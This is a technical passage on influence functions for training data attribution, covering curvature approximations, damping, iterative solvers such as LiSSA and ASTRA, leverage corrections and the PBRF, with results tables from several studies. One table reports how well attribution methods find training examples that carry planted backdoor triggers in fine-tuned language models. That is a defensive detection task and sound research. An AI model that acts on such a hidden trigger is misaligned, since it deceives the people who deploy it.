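In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues also measured how much each approximation lowers the accuracy of influence scores for their small tanh networks trained on the Digits dataset. For each setting, they drew 100 random halves of the 1,617 training images and retrained 50 times on each half with different random seeds. Averaging over the seeds removes much of the training randomness from the measured effects. They computed the LDS for 179 test images with five curvature matrices: the Hessian, G, block-diagonal G, EK-FAC and K-FAC.

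The table gives results for networks of depth 8 and width 16. The error is how far the approximate inverse is from undoing the true Hessian. Each cell gives the step's share of the total increase in error from the Hessian to K-FAC, followed by its share of the total fall in LDS.

| Step | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to G | 3.5% / 71.6% | 2.6% / 19.4% | 0.04% / 5.2% |
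| G to block-diagonal G | 6.7% / 13.1% | 12.6% / 26.3% | 8.3% / 47.0% |
| Block-diagonal G to EK-FAC | 29.6% / −2.3% | 26.8% / 30.4% | 50.7% / 8.7% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2% / 17.6% | 58.1% / 24.0% | 41.0% / 39.2% |

The last step, which replaces the measured eigenvalues with products, causes 41% to 60% of the added error but a smaller share of the fall in LDS at every training length. After 10 epochs, dropping the residual term R causes 3.5% of the added error but about 72% of the fall in LDS. One possible reason is that the Hessian still has strong negative curvature then, so dropping R can reverse the sign of some contributions to a score, whereas an inaccurate positive eigenvalue only changes their size.

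Hong and colleagues also varied the depth and width, with 100 epochs of training. Across all eight settings, the last step caused 35% to 70% of the added error and 18% to 46% of the fall in LDS. In their abstract, they attribute the majority of both to K-FAC's eigenvalues. This is true of the error in five settings, but it is not true of the LDS in any. Dropping the blocks between layers lowered LDS the most in three settings, and the last step did so in two. Correcting the eigenvalues therefore recovers some of the lost LDS, but less than half.

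The remaining errors grew with depth, as the blocks between layers became a larger part of G and the Kronecker eigenbasis matched the true eigenvectors less closely. EK-FAC cannot correct either problem, but it can precondition iterative methods that do.

These percentages are shares of a gap, and after 1,000 epochs all five matrices gave similar LDS values, so 39% of the gap is a small amount. The shares also depend on the order of the steps. Uncertainty was considerable for deep networks and short training, so the slight improvement from EK-FAC after 10 epochs may be noise. Hong and colleagues used no damping and did not test whether a different cut-off for small eigenvalues would change the results.

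### Does the correction help in language models?

Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear benefit from the eigenvalue correction in a language model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. Each test sentence contained one of four grammatical constructions. For each one, they ranked 500,000 training sentences by influence and counted how many of the top ten contained the same construction. The table shows these counts as percentages, with damping of 0.1.

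| Construction | EK-FAC | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexives ("himself") | 37.3 | 37.6 |
| "There is" with quantifiers | 90.0 | 88.8 |
| Questions with "which" or "who" | 48.1 | 48.1 |
| Negative polarity items ("anymore") | 48.8 | 49.1 |
| Average | 56.1 | 55.9 |

With damping of 0.01, the averages were 55.4 and 55.0. In a separate check on 16 pairs of test sentences per construction, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was at least 0.97. Sindlinger and colleagues concluded that the correction did not justify another pass over the data and used plain K-FAC in their main experiments.

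The two studies measured different things, so this doesn't contradict the Digits results. Finding relevant sentences requires only that a few of them stay at the top of the ranking. The LDS adds up the scores of half the training set, so small errors on many ordinary examples can change it. Sindlinger and colleagues also scaled every gradient vector to length 1, which removes some errors in the size of the scores. They compressed the gradients with random projections, whose noise could hide a small improvement.

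Damping also reduces the difference between the two methods. In the recovery example, K-FAC's curvature for the small clinic is 2.6 times too large. With damping of 0.1, the values become 0.123 and 0.109, a difference of only 13%. The Digits experiments did not use damping, which would have reduced the effect of such errors.

However, damping and a larger network don't always make the correction unnecessary. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used damping with diffusion models that contain convolutions and attention, and report that the correction "improves performance notably". Their main measure was the LDS, as in the Digits study. The choice of measure may therefore explain much of the disagreement, but none of the three studies tested both measures on the same model. For now, the extra pass seems worthwhile for predicting the effects of retraining but hard to justify for finding relevant text.

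K-FAC has another practical advantage when we store compressed gradients, because the square root of its inverse splits into one matrix for the layer's inputs and another for its signals. We can multiply these into the two small matrices of a two-sided projection, like LoGra's, to apply the curvature and compress the gradient in one operation. EK-FAC's measured eigenvalues don't split this way. When Sindlinger and colleagues combined the two operations for K-FAC, its average fell from 55.9% to 54.1%. Part of this drop may come from the damping, which they then had to apply to each factor separately.

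## Inverting the curvature matrix: damping and iterative solvers

Multiplying a gradient by the inverse curvature matrix scales its component along each eigenvector by 1/h, where h is the eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalues therefore have the largest effect, and they are also the hardest to estimate accurately relative to their size.

Damping adds a constant λ to every eigenvalue h, so the factor becomes 1/(h + λ). The main alternative is to choose a cut-off, invert the eigenvalues above it exactly, and set the factor to zero for the rest. The table compares the two for λ = 0.01 and a cut-off at 0.01.

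| Eigenvalue | Exact inverse | Damped inverse | Inverse with cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0999 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.09 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 99.0 | 0 |

Damping barely affects the steepest direction, and it keeps every factor below 1/λ = 100. If we estimate the smallest eigenvalue as 0.0002 instead of 0.0001, the exact inverse falls from 10,000 to 5,000, but the damped inverse only falls from 99.0 to 98.0. Damping also avoids the cut-off's jump at its threshold, where an eigenvalue of 0.0101 gets a factor of 99 and one of 0.0099 gets zero. However, damping is equivalent to penalising movement away from the trained parameters, so it changes what the influence score measures.

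If we draw the labels from the model, the mean squared gradient component along each eigenvector of the Fisher matrix F equals the corresponding eigenvalue h. Without damping, each direction therefore contributes h × 1/h = 1 to an average example's influence on itself, so flat directions contribute as much as steep ones despite their small gradients. With λ = 0.01, the three directions in the table contribute 0.999, 0.909 and 0.0099.

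Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how much an eigenvalue cut-off reduces accuracy in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*. They computed influence scores for two small image classifiers with λ = 0.0001, keeping only the directions with eigenvalues above a cut-off, which they lowered in tenfold steps from 0.1 to 0.00001. The high cut-offs gave clearly lower LDS values.

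### Conjugate gradients

In a large network we can't compute the eigenvectors, but we can multiply the GGN, G, by a vector without forming the matrix. Iterative solvers use these products to minimise

q(u) = ½ uᵀ(G + λI)u − uᵀv,

where v is the gradient we want to multiply by the inverse. The slope of q is (G + λI)u − v, so its minimum is at u = (G + λI)⁻¹v.

The conjugate gradient method works as follows:

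1. Start with u = 0, and use v as the first search direction.
2. Move along the search direction to the lowest point of q. This takes one multiplication by G + λI.
3. Compute the remaining error, v − (G + λI)u.
4. Add a multiple of the old search direction to this error to get the new direction. Choose the multiple so that moving in the new direction doesn't undo the minimisation along the old one.
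5. Repeat from step 2 until the error is small.

With exact arithmetic, the method takes at most as many steps as the matrix has distinct eigenvalues, so it would solve the three-eigenvalue example in three steps. In general, the number of steps grows with the square root of the ratio of the largest damped eigenvalue to the smallest.

The weakness of conjugate gradients is that step 4 relies on the matrix staying the same. If we estimate G from a different random batch at each step, the new direction can undo earlier progress. To keep the matrix fixed, we have to go through the whole dataset, or one large fixed batch, at every step. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues say this is why researchers usually prefer methods that tolerate random batches.

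### LiSSA

Koh and Liang used such a method, LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm), to compute influence scores:

1. Start with u = v.
2. Draw a random batch of training examples and compute G̃u, where G̃ is the batch's estimate of G.
3. Replace u with u − η(G̃u + λu − v), where η is the step size.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for J steps. Some versions average the results of several runs.

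This is ordinary stochastic gradient descent on q. On average, each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector by 1 − η(h + λ). The steepest direction limits the step size, so flat directions converge slowly. In the three-eigenvalue example, the largest safe step is about 0.1. At that step size, the steepest direction converges in one step, but the error in the flattest shrinks by only 0.1% per step, so removing 99% of it takes about 4,600 steps.

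Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions*, show how to choose LiSSA's settings from two properties of G: its largest eigenvalue h_max and its trace, the sum of all its eigenvalues. We can estimate both by multiplying G by random vectors. Their rules are:

- **Step size:** η = 1/(h_max + λ).
- **Batch size:** at least about 2 × trace/h_max.
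- **Number of steps:** about 2/(ηλ), which leaves up to 14% of the initial error in the flattest directions.

The batch size matters because the loss on a small batch can have far higher curvature than the average loss. Suppose each of 100 examples has a curvature of 100 along its own separate direction. Averaged over the examples, the curvature is 1 in all 100 directions, which suggests a step size of 1. But with a batch of one example, that step multiplies the error along the example's direction by 1 − 100 = −99. The trace is 100 and h_max is 1, so the rule gives a batch size of about 200. On the image classifier ResNet-18, batches of 10 converged more slowly than batches of 100, even when Klochkov and Liu averaged ten of the small-batch runs to use the same amount of data.

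The table gives their estimates and recommended settings for λ = 5.

| Model | Largest eigenvalue | Step size | Minimum batch | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 270 | 0.003 | 100 images | 150 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 780 | 0.001 | 30 tokens | 500 |
| Llama 1, 7 billion | 1,600 | 0.0005 | 50 tokens | 1,000 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 5,600 | 0.0002 | 200 tokens | 2,000 |

For the language models, a single passage of text is a large enough batch. Each step takes three forward passes and one backward pass, and the code can run on a 7-billion-parameter model with four A100 GPUs. But these step counts depend on heavy damping. With λ = 0.01, the same rule would require 320,000 steps for Llama.

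Stopping early has an effect similar to extra damping. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues show that J steps starting from zero give approximately the same result as running to convergence with damping λ + 1/(ηJ). If we stop after 100 steps in the three-eigenvalue example, the extra damping is about 0.1, ten times the λ we chose. According to *DataInf* (2023), people often assume that LiSSA converges in a reasonable number of steps, so published influence scores may use much more damping than their stated λ.

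### ASTRA

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues developed ASTRA to speed up the slow directions. It replaces LiSSA's update with

u ← u − η(P + λI)⁻¹(G̃u + λu − v),

where P is the EK-FAC approximation of G. Multiplying by (P + λI)⁻¹ is called preconditioning. It makes steps longer in directions that EK-FAC estimates to be flat and shorter in directions it estimates to be steep.

Suppose EK-FAC has the right eigenvectors but estimates the eigenvalues 10, 0.1 and 0.0001 as 8, 0.2 and 0.001. With λ = 0.01, the preconditioned curvatures are 1.25, 0.52 and 0.92. They differ by a factor of 2.4 at most, compared with about 1,000 before preconditioning. Starting from zero with η = 1, the first step gives the EK-FAC answer, and seven steps reduce the error below 1% in every direction. Real runs take longer because the batches are noisy and EK-FAC's eigenvectors are inexact.

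The approximation P affects only the speed of convergence. The solution depends on G itself, so ASTRA can correct EK-FAC's errors, including its omission of curvature between layers. It can't restore the residual term R, which G omits.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues compared the methods on regression, image classification and a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. ASTRA gave a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost all settings. Its LDS was typically around 0.5 with one trained model, and often around 0.6 when they averaged influence scores from several. The largest gain was for ResNet-9, a convolutional image classifier, where ASTRA with averaging reached an LDS of 0.6 and EK-FAC reached 0.25. EK-FAC makes extra assumptions for convolutions, which may explain its low LDS.

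ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, and the same step size worked in all four comparisons with LiSSA, whose best step size varied from 0.01 to 1. Each query requires the extra steps, but they add little computation when we search a whole dataset, because computing a gradient for every training example takes much more.

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) instead concludes that EK-FAC has a much smaller error than LiSSA in large models because, unlike LiSSA, it doesn't need to converge. However, the derivation assumes that EK-FAC has the same eigenvectors as G, which removes one of the main errors that an iterative solver can correct. EK-FAC may still be more accurate if LiSSA stops early, but ASTRA's results show that more iterations can improve on EK-FAC.

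### Choosing the damping

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, found that the LDS can be very sensitive to small changes in settings. When they computed influence scores with conjugate gradients, raising the damping λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. Part of this effect may come from the solver, since they ran only ten steps by default and weaker damping slows convergence.

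They also explain why keeping more dimensions sometimes lowered the LDS in TRAK, the attribution method based on random projections, even though more dimensions should preserve more information. The damping was too weak for the larger matrix. With well-chosen damping, more dimensions did improve the score.

To avoid the retraining needed to tune λ against the LDS, Wang, Deng and colleagues propose an indicator that needs only the trained model. It uses the empirical Fisher E. If uⱼ is the query gradient's component along the eigenvector with eigenvalue hⱼ, the indicator is

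ξ = t₂/√(t₁t₃), where tₖ = Σⱼ hⱼuⱼ²/(hⱼ + λ)ᵏ.

They average ξ over a set of queries and choose the λ that brings it closest to 0.5. In the formula, ξ approaches 1 when λ is so large that every direction gets nearly the same factor 1/(h + λ), and it is small when a few flat directions get much larger factors than the rest. A value of 0.5 therefore limits the effect of the flat directions without removing the effect of curvature.

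The theory behind the method only partly justifies this value. Wang, Deng and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that accuracy rises with λ when λ is small and keeps rising as long as ξ is below a second quantity. Computing that quantity requires retraining, so they replace it with 0.5. Values of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well. They tested the method in six settings with image and music models, but not on a text model. It usually chose a good λ, often close to the best one, while setting λ to a fixed percentile of the eigenvalues did not work consistently.

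For diffusion models, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that any sufficiently small λ worked reasonably well with EK-FAC (they used 10⁻⁸ by default), whereas TRAK often failed with weak damping. A likely reason is that TRAK used E with 32,768 projected dimensions, while their smallest dataset had 5,000 images. With more dimensions than examples, scores based on E barely distinguish the training examples unless the damping is strong enough. EK-FAC approximated F using 250 random samples per image, so it had far more gradients to estimate the curvature from.

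Values of λ from different papers are hard to compare because some papers average the curvature over examples, some average it over tokens, and others sum it. It is more useful to compare each λ with the eigenvalues of the curvature matrix it damps.

### Does damping swamp the curvature in language models?

If λ is much larger than every eigenvalue that matters, the damped inverse is close to I/λ. Influence scores then reduce to plain dot products between gradients, and estimating the curvature wastes computation. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) argues that this happens in large models because nearly all of their eigenvalues are close to zero, and uses this to justify measuring uncertainty by gradient length alone.

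Their main empirical support comes from *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models with LoRA and measured how often the top-ranked training example was of the same kind as the query. For example, if a query contained a backdoor trigger, a phrase that sets off a planted behaviour, the method had to find training examples with the same trigger. The table shows the percentages for Llama 2. DataInf is a faster approximation that averages the inverses for individual examples instead of inverting the average.

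| Task | Dot product | LiSSA | DataInf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples (25% of the data) | 29.2 | 40.8 | 52.5 |
| Emotions | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 |
| Sentence transformations | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 |
| Maths problems | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 |
| Three backdoor triggers | 32.7 | 37.0 | 52.0 |
| Five backdoor triggers | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 |

LiSSA and the dot product gave similar results on most tasks, and for Mistral they never differed by more than 0.1 percentage points. Grünefeld and colleagues cite a similar observation from *DataInf* for a 13-billion-parameter model.

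These results fit the claim, but they could also mean that LiSSA didn't converge. LiSSA starts from the gradient, so its scores begin as plain dot products and stay close to them if the steps are too few or too small. Strong damping is also more likely after fine-tuning on a small dataset, because the curvature of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as the model fits its examples. DataInf's results on the same tasks differ greatly from the dot product's, so curvature estimates can still change the ranking. This difference doesn't show that accurate curvature helps, because DataInf is a crude approximation and did worse than the dot product on some tasks.

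The argument from eigenvalues is incomplete because it counts directions without accounting for how much of the gradient lies in each. Klochkov and Liu's estimates imply that the trace of G for Llama 1 is about 40,000. With λ = 5, at most 8,000 of its 7 billion directions can have a curvature above λ, so damping dominates in almost all of them. But the steepest direction, with an estimated curvature of 1,600, alone accounts for about 4% of the average squared gradient length if we draw the labels from the model. The damped inverse multiplies the component in that direction by 1/1,605, whereas I/λ would multiply it by 1/5. The two would be nearly equal in every direction only if λ were much larger than 1,600.

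Klochkov and Liu also tested whether this difference affects the scores. They took ten factual sentences and a paraphrase of each, and compared their gradients in OPT with and without the inverse curvature. Unrelated sentences generally looked more similar without it, so including it made them easier to tell from paraphrases. They suggest that the steepest directions represent general features of language that most sentences share. The test is small. The printed step size, 0.003, may be a misprint, because it is too large for LiSSA to converge given their estimate of the largest eigenvalue.

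Retraining gives stronger evidence that curvature helps, though only in smaller models. In experiments by Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, accuracy kept rising as the solver converged in flatter directions, and ASTRA's scores predicted the results of retraining better than TracIn's gradient dot products. *Better Hessians Matter* likewise found that more accurate curvature improved the scores. For a large language model, we can at least check whether curvature could help before running a compute-heavy inversion, by estimating the largest eigenvalue and comparing it with λ. If λ is much larger, the plain dot product will give almost the same ranking.

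## What an influence function computes in a trained network

An influence score can be far from the true effect of removing a training example, even with an exact inverse of the curvature matrix. The formula gives the effect of reducing the example's weight very slightly, starting from a minimum of the training loss. Removing the example reduces its weight to zero, and training usually stops before reaching a minimum.

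### Deriving the formula

Write ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss on example i and L(θ) for the average training loss. We can remove the example gradually by subtracting a growing multiple of its loss:

Q(θ, ε) = L(θ) − εℓᵢ(θ).

At ε = 0 this is the original training loss, and at ε = 1/N the example no longer contributes. Let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise Q, so that θ(0) = θ*. The influence formula follows in five steps, each with its own assumption:

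1. The slope is zero at a minimum, so ∇L(θ(ε)) − ε∇ℓᵢ(θ(ε)) = 0. For this to hold at ε = 0, training must have converged.
2. Differentiate with respect to ε, which gives [∇²L − ε∇²ℓᵢ] dθ/dε − ∇ℓᵢ = 0. The losses must have second derivatives.
3. Set ε = 0 and solve for dθ/dε = H⁻¹gᵢ. H must be invertible, and the implicit function theorem then guarantees that the minimum moves smoothly for small ε. Koh and Liang assume a strictly convex loss, which also means that retraining can reach only one minimum.
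4. Extend this slope to ε = 1/N, which gives θ(1/N) − θ* ≈ H⁻¹gᵢ/N. This treats the path of the minimum as a straight line.
5. Multiply by the query's gradient u. By the chain rule, the query's loss changes by about uᵀH⁻¹gᵢ/N. This treats the query's loss as linear over the shift.

### A line through three points

A small regression shows how much the straight-line assumption can matter. The model is y = θx, the training points are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 4), and the loss is half the squared error, summed over the points. The total curvature is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, and the best fit is θ = (1 + 4 + 12)/14 = 1.214. The predicted change in θ from removing a point is that point's gradient divided by 14.

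| Point removed | Gradient | Predicted change in θ | True change in θ | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.214 | 0.0153 | 0.0165 | 1/14 |
| (2, 2) | 0.857 | 0.061 | 0.086 | 4/14 |
| (3, 4) | −1.071 | −0.077 | −0.214 | 9/14 |

Without (3, 4), θ = 1 fits the other two points exactly, so θ falls by 0.214, nearly three times the prediction. If (3, 4) has weight w, the best fit is θ = (5 + 12w)/(5 + 9w). The loss is smooth and convex and the fit is at its minimum, so the whole error comes from treating θ as linear in w. The slope of θ with respect to w is 0.077 at w = 1 but rises to 0.6 at w = 0, because removing the point's loss also removes its curvature. Dividing −1.071 by the remaining 5 units of curvature, instead of the original 14, gives the correct change of −0.214.

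In this model, a point's leverage is its share of the total curvature. Dividing the predicted change by one minus the leverage replaces the total curvature with the curvature that remains once the point is removed, so −0.077/(5/14) gives −0.214. For (1, 1), the same correction changes 0.0153 to 0.0165.

With several inputs, the leverage of example i in linear regression is xᵢᵀC⁻¹xᵢ, where xᵢ is its vector of inputs and C is the total curvature. The correction is still exact. Leverage is also the amount by which the prediction at xᵢ would rise if the label there rose by 1, so a leverage near 1 means that the prediction depends almost entirely on that label. The leverages add up to the number of parameters or, with a penalty on large parameters, to MacKay's count of the parameters that the data determine. Plain influence estimates are therefore accurate when the examples far outnumber the parameters,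 except for examples with unusually high leverage.

In the small clinic from the first section, the formula predicted that the query's loss would rise by 0.5, but it rose by 1.5. Each patient there has a leverage of 1/2, so the correction doubles the prediction to 1.0. The remaining error of 0.5 comes from treating the query's loss as linear.

### Rescaled scores and groups of examples

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) applies the leverage correction to machine learning by multiplying each example's gradient by the inverse of the total Hessian computed without that example. This is one Newton step towards the minimum after the example is removed, and it is exact for any quadratic loss. In logistic regression the leverage is π(1 − π)xᵀC⁻¹x, where π is the predicted probability, so rescaling every score requires no further matrix inversion.

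Tests of the method used logistic regression on five classification tasks involving images, emails and sound recordings, with between 0.1% and 5% of the training data removed. Plain influence usually underestimated the effect of removal, and the rescaled scores were much closer to the retraining results. The email dataset has 4,137 examples and 3,294 features, so its average leverage could be as high as 0.8, which corresponds to a correction factor of 5.

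This work also helps explain why plain influence scores are often far too small but still correlate well with the true effects. If all the examples have similar leverage, every score is too small by a similar factor, so the ranking changes little. In a task with photographs of cats and dogs, plain influence also ranked the removed groups incorrectly, while the rescaled scores were accurate.

For a group, both methods add up the scores of the individual examples. The three-point regression shows what the sum misses.

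| Points removed | Sum of predicted changes | Sum of rescaled changes | True change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (2, 2) | 0.077 | 0.102 | 0.119 |
| (1, 1) and (3, 4) | −0.061 | −0.198 | −0.214 |
| (2, 2) and (3, 4) | −0.015 | −0.129 | −0.214 |

In the last row, the plain scores of 0.061 and −0.077 nearly cancel, although removing the two points has a large effect. The rescaled sum is better but still too small, because rescaling corrects each point as if the other were still present. It uses remaining curvatures of 10 and 5, but removing both points leaves a curvature of only 1. Similar examples cause the same problem. If the training set contained (3, 4) twice, removing one copy would lower θ by 0.047 and removing both would lower it by 0.261, but the exact leave-one-out effects add up to only 0.093.

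A Newton step that subtracts the whole group's curvature at once gives the true change in every row. However, it needs a new inverse for each group. We also can no longer find the group of k examples with the largest predicted effect by taking the k highest scores, as we can when a group's predicted effect is the sum of its examples' scores.

*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) calculates how much more accurate the Newton step is than the influence function. It analyses logistic regression with n examples and d Gaussian features when k random examples are removed. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the Newton step's error is proportional to kd/n², and the difference between the Newton and influence estimates is proportional to (k + d)√(kd)/n², which is larger by a factor of (k + d)/√(kd). With 100 features and one example removed,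 the influence function's error is on the order of ten times the Newton step's. The proof requires k and d to be much smaller than √n, so the result does not cover models with more parameters than examples.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the plain estimate of the parameter shift and corrects the treatment of the query's loss by including that loss's curvature. This adds a term for every pair of examples in the group, which is positive when the two removals change the query's prediction in similar ways. In tests on models from logistic regression to a small image classifier, the method ranked the effects of removing groups better than plain influence did. However, it doesn't correct for leverage, and it raises the predicted change for the single patient at the small clinic only from 0.5 to 0.625.

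### Five gaps between influence and retraining

In a neural network, the assumptions of convergence and a single minimum usually fail as well. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divide the resulting discrepancy into five parts:

- **Warm-start gap:** Retraining from scratch can reach a different minimum from continuing at the trained parameters. The formula describes a small move away from the trained parameters, so it is closer to continued training.
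- **Proximity gap:** Damping penalises movement away from the trained parameters, which shrinks the predicted shift.
- **Non-convergence gap:** If training stopped early, continuing without the example also completes the unfinished training.
- **Linearisation error:** The formula replaces a curved path with a straight line. The leverage error belongs here.
- **Solver error:** LiSSA and similar methods only approximate the product with the inverse matrix.

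A single weight can illustrate the warm-start gap. Suppose only one training example involves this weight, and training raised it from 0 to 1 to fit that example. If we retrain from scratch without the example, the weight stays at 0. If we delete the example and continue training, the weight stays at 1 because no other example affects it. The influence score is zero because a perfectly fitted example has no gradient. Rescaling the score to correct for leverage can't help, because the example's leverage is 1 and the corrected score becomes 0/0.

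To illustrate the non-convergence gap, suppose we stop the three-point regression early, at θ = 1. Continuing without the point (1, 1) moves θ to 1.231, a change of 0.231. But continuing with all three points would have moved it to 1.214, so removing the point accounts for only 0.016 of the change.

To measure the gaps, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time. For each deletion they retrained the network several times, introducing one approximation at a time, and measured how far the network's outputs on the training data moved at each stage. The table shows the average distances, which are comparable within a row but not between rows because the networks have different outputs.

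| Network and dataset | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, Concrete | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
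| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The warm-start and non-convergence gaps are large in every neural network in the study, and the proximity gap is large in most. Linearisation and solver errors are usually negligible, except in the transformer, where the linearisation error is about a sixth of the proximity gap. The transformer was the only language model tested, and it had two layers and trained for only ten epochs, so the study doesn't establish how large these errors are in modern language models.

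These results also show that rescaling has limited benefit in a neural network, because the linearisation error it reduces was among the smallest errors for single examples in these networks. That error matters most in logistic regression with many features. In the networks, it increased sharply when larger groups were removed and was smaller in wider networks. Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay reduced all five components.

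### How much the low correlation proves

The correlation between the predicted changes in test loss and the results of leave-one-out retraining was 0.999 for logistic regression but 0.03 for a multilayer perceptron, a network of fully connected layers. Koh and Liang had earlier reported that influence scores matched retraining for a convolutional network. But they continued training from the trained parameters, which avoids the warm-start gap, and checked only the 100 training images with the largest scores. Bae and colleagues removed random examples, most of which probably have very small effects.

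Small effects are hard to measure with a single retraining run. In the gap measurements, the network retrained from scratch and the one that continued training started from the same initial parameters and saw the same batch order throughout the original run. They differed mainly in whether the deleted example was present during that time. The warm-start gap is therefore the lasting effect of training on the example, plus the chance differences that build up between the two runs. On FashionMNIST the gap was 2.97, which seems far too large for one image among 6,000, so chance differences probably account for most of it.

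Sindlinger and colleagues also note that leave-one-out results are very sensitive to randomness in retraining. The correlation of 0.03 shows that influence scores can't predict the result of a single retraining run. They could still predict the average over many runs, and correlations are moderate in tests that remove half the data at a time.

### Building the PBRF

Bae and colleagues define a different target for influence scores, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let θˢ be the parameters at which training stopped, whether or not it converged. The PBRF for example j is the θ that minimises

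(1/N) Σᵢ D(f(xᵢ, θ), f(xᵢ, θˢ)) − εℓⱼ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

The first term keeps the predictions on the training inputs close to those of the trained network. D is the Bregman divergence, the loss at the new outputs minus its linear approximation around the old outputs. For half the squared error, D is half the squared change in the output, and for cross-entropy it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old predicted probabilities to the new ones. In both cases, minimising the first term is equivalent to training on the trained network's predictions instead of the original labels. The second term raises the loss on example j, and setting ε = 1/N corresponds to removing that example. The third term is the damping penalty.

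This objective eliminates three of the gaps by changing the target. Optimisation starts from θˢ, which removes the warm-start gap. The target includes the same damping as the formula, which removes the proximity gap. At ε = 0, θˢ already minimises the objective, so unfinished training no longer causes a gap.

The objective also removes the error from replacing the Hessian H with the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix G. D subtracts the linear term of the loss in the outputs, so the residual term R vanishes and the curvature of the objective at θˢ is exactly G + λI. The usual influence formula with a damped G is therefore the exact first derivative of the PBRF, and only the linearisation and solver errors remain.

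The correlation between influence scores and the PBRF was 0.97 for the multilayer perceptron and ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 across five image classifiers trained on MNIST. The rankings agreed less well in some cases, with a rank correlation of 0.52 for LeNet, a small convolutional network.

Linearisation errors are larger when groups of examples are removed. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tests a correction for groups against the PBRF. The method divides the removed examples into clusters, computes the parameter shift for each cluster, and sets how much of each shift to apply after subtracting the group's own curvature. It predicted the PBRF better than the plain sum of influence scores did, and it takes less computation than a full Newton step because it adjusts only one number per cluster.

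### Is the PBRF worth knowing?

One objection to the PBRF is that it doesn't measure what users want to know, which is what a network would have learned without an example. It measures how a network that has already learned the example would change if we pushed up the loss on that example. For the weight that training raised from 0 to 1, the PBRF is zero, even though training would never have raised it without the example. This matters for questions about contribution, such as how much to pay the owner of some training data or which documents to exclude before training a new model.

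The high correlation doesn't resolve the objection, because the PBRF includes the same damping as the formula. In the three-point regression without damping, the PBRF for (3, 4) is the true leave-one-out change of −0.214. With total damping of 126, the PBRF becomes −0.0082 and the influence formula gives −0.0077. These agree to within 7%, but both are about 26 times smaller than the true change. The formula can therefore approximate the PBRF accurately whether or not the PBRF is a useful target.

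However, some gaps count less against the PBRF than others. An estimate of the effect of removing an example shouldn't include the effect of longer training. Bae and colleagues tested a version of retraining that subtracts this effect by continuing training twice, once with the example and once without it, and taking the difference. The table shows how strongly influence scores, computed with the Hessian rather than G, correlated with three targets.

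| Dataset | Continued training without the example | Difference between two continued runs | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Agreement with the difference between two continued runs is stronger evidence that an influence estimate is useful than agreement with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), because the runs use the ordinary training loss without a damping penalty. The difference still excludes what the network learned from the example before the runs began.

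Wei and colleagues recommend the same subtraction, averaged over random training orders, for people who have only the final model, such as those who download one. They argue that these users can measure how sensitive the finished model is to an example, but not how much the example contributed to training. In their experiments, simple gradient products approximated this sensitivity better than influence scores at first, but influence scores lost less accuracy as the further training continued.

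The PBRF is most useful for questions about a model that already exists, such as which of its training labels are wrong. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of a set of MNIST images and ranked every image by its influence on itself. Checking the 20% with the highest PBRF scores found more than 80% of the mislabelled images, and influence scores also worked much better than checking at random. A mislabelled image stands out because the network has to fit its label even though similar images are labelled differently, and this can be detected without retraining from scratch.

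Influence scores can also be used to correct a model's mistakes. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) show in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* that the scores become less predictive as training continues, even without randomness, because the parameters trained with and without a given example drift apart. The drift is small over a few steps, and they corrected wrong predictions by briefly fine-tuning on influential examples.

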